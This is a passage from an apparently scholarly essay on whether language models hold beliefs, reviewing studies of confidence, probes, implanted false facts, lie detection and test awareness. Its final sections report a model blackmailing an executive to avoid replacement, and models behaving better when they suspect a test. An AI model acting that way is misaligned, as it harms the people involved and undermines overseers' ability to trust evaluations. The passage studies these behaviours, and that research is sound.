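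In one experiment, models estimated the probabilities of future events, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then saw the market's probability for each event and decided how to bet $100. No model placed more than 79 per cent of its bets on the side its stated confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. Most of the models had bet sensibly on a coin toss when the market put heads at 25 or 75 per cent, so they could handle a simple bet.

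The models may have revised their estimates after seeing the market's figure, but this should rarely reverse a bet. A model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance and then sees a market figure of 30 might reasonably lower its estimate to 40. It should then bet less, but still on the event. A more likely mistake is to bet on whichever outcome seems more probable and ignore the price. If the model's estimate is 60 per cent and the market's is 80, the model should bet against the event, even though it thinks the event will probably happen. The coin toss could not have revealed this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more probable.

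The directions of the bets correlated at around 90 per cent between two sets of instructions about how to value money, so something fairly stable was producing them. But it was either different from what the confidence questions measured or badly translated into bets.

In a second experiment, which resembled the pedestrian's look, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues tested whether models searched more often when their confidence was lower, without assuming any particular threshold for searching. Even a very cautious model should show this pattern. Most did to a moderate degree, but some combinations of model and measure showed almost no relationship, which excessive caution cannot explain. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and models sometimes gave up confident answers while defending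 doubtful ones. However, giving up an answer may be weak evidence that a model has changed its mind if training has taught it to placate users.

Pal and colleagues find it plausible that their measures of confidence miss whatever the models act on. They find it equally plausible that the models have no fixed confidence.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap. Models told of heavy penalties for wrong answers kept answering, even though their stated confidence would have been a useful guide to which questions to decline. This seems to conflict with how closely GPT-5.6 Terra followed its instructions about kidney disease. But these models had to judge their own answers rather than a patient, and training that rewards guessing could make them reluctant to decline. Stated confidence may also reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than how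 likely the answer is to be right, as Kumaran (2026) reports in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

### Decisions that contain more than the report

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test that doesn't require knowing how heavily the model weighs each error. They described patients to a model and, in one conversation, asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

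If the probability a model states is its real credence, its decision whether to diagnose a patient should give no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and 40 per cent of those it diagnoses turn out to be ill, compared with 20 per cent of those it does not. Its decisions then draw on information missing from its stated probabilities. A low threshold for diagnosis could not produce this difference, because it would lead to the same decision for every patient to whom the model assigned the same credence.

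The test cannot always distinguish belief from caution. Suppose a model underestimates how much age raises the risk of heart disease, but puts more weight on avoiding missed diagnoses in older patients. Among patients for whom it states the same probability of disease, the older ones will be ill more often and the model will diagnose them more often, even though it reported its credence sincerely. Yamin and colleagues exclude this possibility by assumption, because no observation could distinguish such preferences from a belief. They count whatever carries information about the illness as part of the belief.

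The study tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, because adding the model's decision to its stated probability of disease improved predictions of who was ill. The improvement was small for the stronger models, averaging about 5 or 6 per cent, but was 15 per cent for Llama. A second test checked whether choices shift steadily towards actions that suit a diseased patient as the stated probability rises. Nine combinations clearly passed, six gave results compatible with no shift at some steps, and one failed.

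Yamin and colleagues prove that passing both tests shows only that some roughly rational agent could sincerely hold the reported credences and act as the model does. They point out that a clever enough deceiver could also pass. For example, a model might always report half its true credence. Its reports would still contain all its information, and an observer who did not know its preferences would conclude it had a lower threshold.

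The strong models' small failures are compatible with the coherence Smolin and Wilder found. A model that rounds its probabilities, or gives a slightly different one in each conversation, will fail the test even if one underlying estimate guides everything it does. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the test using *z*, which they inferred from all 16 answers, the relative leftover information was below 5 per cent for the strong models.

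| | Pal and colleagues | Yamin and colleagues | Smolin and Wilder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna |
| Measure of belief | stated number, token probabilities or repeated answers | one stated probability | a number inferred from many answers |
| Question | Do actions follow confidence? | Does the report contain all the information in the decision? | Does one number predict the other answers? |
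| Main result | at most 79% of bets on the right side | all 16 combinations fail, the strongest models narrowly | concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95 for capable models |

The newest models did best, but the studies also used different tasks and standards, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

A model's stated probabilities can also contradict each other, even when it makes no decision. Suppose it says that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of disease and that a blood test is equally likely to come back high or normal. If it would give 50 per cent after a high result and 20 per cent after a normal one, its first figure should have been the average of the two, 35 per cent. Yamin and colleagues found that models typically broke this rule by more than a statistical program trained on the true frequencies did. Models that did well on the decision tests did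 not reliably do well on this one.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from Bayes' rule when they receive new evidence. Some methods of having the model take the evidence into account gave nearly Bayesian results. With others, the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, and these rules often did better on practical tasks. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong, since correct reasoning from a false assumption can make an estimate worse. It is then unclear whether the model's belief is the estimate its assumptions imply or the one that works better in practice.

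In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation but often broke basic rules of probability between conversations. For example, a model might give rain a higher probability in one conversation than it gives "rain or snow" in another. This agrees with the branching experiment and suggests that a single conversation is the best place to look for a steady credence. Smolin and Wilder add that people contradict themselves in all these ways too, and few would conclude that people have no beliefs.

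### Looking inside the model

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that bets can reveal what a model believes, because a model cannot receive the money and might not care about it if it could. They recommend looking for a state inside the model that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. Researchers can see and change any number in a model's calculations, which they cannot do with a human brain.

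The usual tool is a probe. As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers collect the activations for many true and false sentences and train the probe, a much smaller program, to tell the two groups apart using only those numbers. If the probe also works on new sentences, the researchers may have found where the model represents truth.

The probe may also have detected something that usually accompanies truth, such as how often people write similar sentences. In earlier work, the two philosophers found that such probes often failed on simple negations. A probe that labels "Paris is in France" as true but goes wrong on "Paris is not in France" is not tracking truth. Yamin and colleagues also worry that a probe's output may partly reflect what it learned from its training labels, rather than only what is in the model, because researchers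 usually label the training sentences themselves.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. It should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation do not both count as true. It should be uniform, working the same way for geography as for medicine. The model should also use it to produce its output.

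The standard of use matters most for telling belief from caution. Suppose researchers find an internal signal that rises when a request looks dangerous, and they increase it artificially. If the model then refuses more often, gives a higher probability of harm and warns the user about it, the signal behaves like a credence. If the model only refuses more often, the researchers may have changed just its threshold for refusing. Even a good signal is unlikely to be a perfect credence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in probe readings and treats them as estimates of how far a model's internal states support a claim. It also distinguishes a belief's strength from its stability, which is how well the belief survives changes in the surrounding information.

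### Facts that researchers have implanted

Researchers can test a method for detecting beliefs by giving a model a new belief. Stewart Slocum and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025), where they tried several ways of making models treat false claims as facts and tested how deeply the models believed them. For example, a model that really believed a false opening date for a bridge should use that date when it estimates how many cars have crossed. It should also keep to the date when challenged, and its activations for the false date should resemble those for facts it learned in the ordinary way.

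Neither stating the claim in a prompt nor editing a small part of the model's internals produced deep belief, but training the model on many artificial documents written as if the claim were true often did. This training worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world, which the model abandoned more easily and represented differently internally.

A claim that a model repeats when asked but drops when challenged is more like something a person accepts for one purpose than something she believes. Slocum and colleagues show that this difference can be measured, because a deeply implanted claim affects tasks that never mention it. Their tests do not depend on whether the claim is true or how the model acquired it, so the document training is a good example of the interpretationist's point that a trained disposition can also be a belief.

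### Why a lie detector needs a settled belief

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker does not believe it. Richard Ren and colleagues applied this idea to language models in the MASK benchmark, published in 2025. They ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then put it in a situation where it has some reason to say otherwise. The second statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the first. A model that is simply mistaken gives the same wrong answer both times, so it does not count as lying.

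The method assumes that the model still has the same belief in the second conversation. Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned, and ordinary attempts to make it drop the claim rarely worked. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. They conclude that simply telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself.

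Many MASK prompts had the opposite problem, because the model seemed not to believe the scenario at all. In one, the model is a secret service agent hiding a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. If the model was writing fiction, it was not lying, just as an author does not lie to her readers when she writes a lie for a character. When Smith and colleagues told models to stop role-playing, the models almost always returned to their usual identity.

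A wrong answer can also be a precaution. In another test, a user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice biology question will help him build a weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and immediately explained that it had done so deliberately. The letter did not express a belief about biology, and given the explanation, it was hardly an attempt to deceive.

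Asking a model what it believes in the same conversation may not expose a lie, because a model that is keeping up a lie has reason to lie again. Researchers then have to rely on what it says in other conversations, and the Qwen experiment shows why that is risky. Smolin and Wilder's results give some support to the idea that capable models have beliefs that a lie could contradict. But they also found that a model's credence can change with the reasoning it happens to write, so a modest difference between two conversations is poor evidence of dishonesty.

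### Models that may be under test

A model that suspects a test has a reason to be careful, whatever it would do otherwise. Suppose that an AI agent could finish a task faster by breaking a rule. If it obeys the rule when nobody is testing it, it loses 1 unit. If it breaks the rule during a test, its developers retrain it, and it loses 99 units by its own standards. Treating real use as a test is then the false positive, and treating a test as real use is the false negative. By the threshold formula, the agent should obey whenever its credence that it is being tested is above

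1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01.

An agent that was 98 per cent sure the situation was real would still obey the rule. Its obedience would not show that it believed it was being tested, just as looking before crossing does not show that a pedestrian believes a car is coming. Nor would it show that the agent cared about the rule. Researchers could learn more by changing how realistic the situation looked, but only if this moved the agent's credence that it was being tested across the threshold at which its behaviour changes. A more convincing test might lower that credence from 0.6 to 0.02 without changing what the agent did.

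Models have some ability to recognise tests. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see various prompts in real use. All except Gemma judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked what job a prompt's writer probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that AI safety researchers wrote the MASK prompts. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) had models sort transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

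These results show what models can work out when asked. Smith and colleagues note that the question may create a suspicion the model did not have before.

Other studies have measured behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 managed emails at a fictional company and discovered that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. Anthropic asked the model to consider whether the situation was a test before it acted. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that the situation was a test.

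The formula predicts otherwise for an agent with a threshold of 0.01, which would hold back even after deciding that the situation was probably real, because a small chance of a test would remain. Claude may have cared little about being caught, or it may have settled on one answer and acted as if it were certain, as three-year-olds seem to do with the coins. The comparison also shows only a correlation, since whatever led Claude to suspect a test in some runs might have improved its behaviour independently of that suspicion.

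Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) dealt with that problem by intervening in the written reasoning of OpenAI models. The models took fewer forbidden actions in secret when their reasoning expressed awareness of a test than when it did not, so the thought of a test can make a model more careful. But the intervention works only on suspicions that a model writes down, and a credence of 0.02 might never appear in its reasoning.
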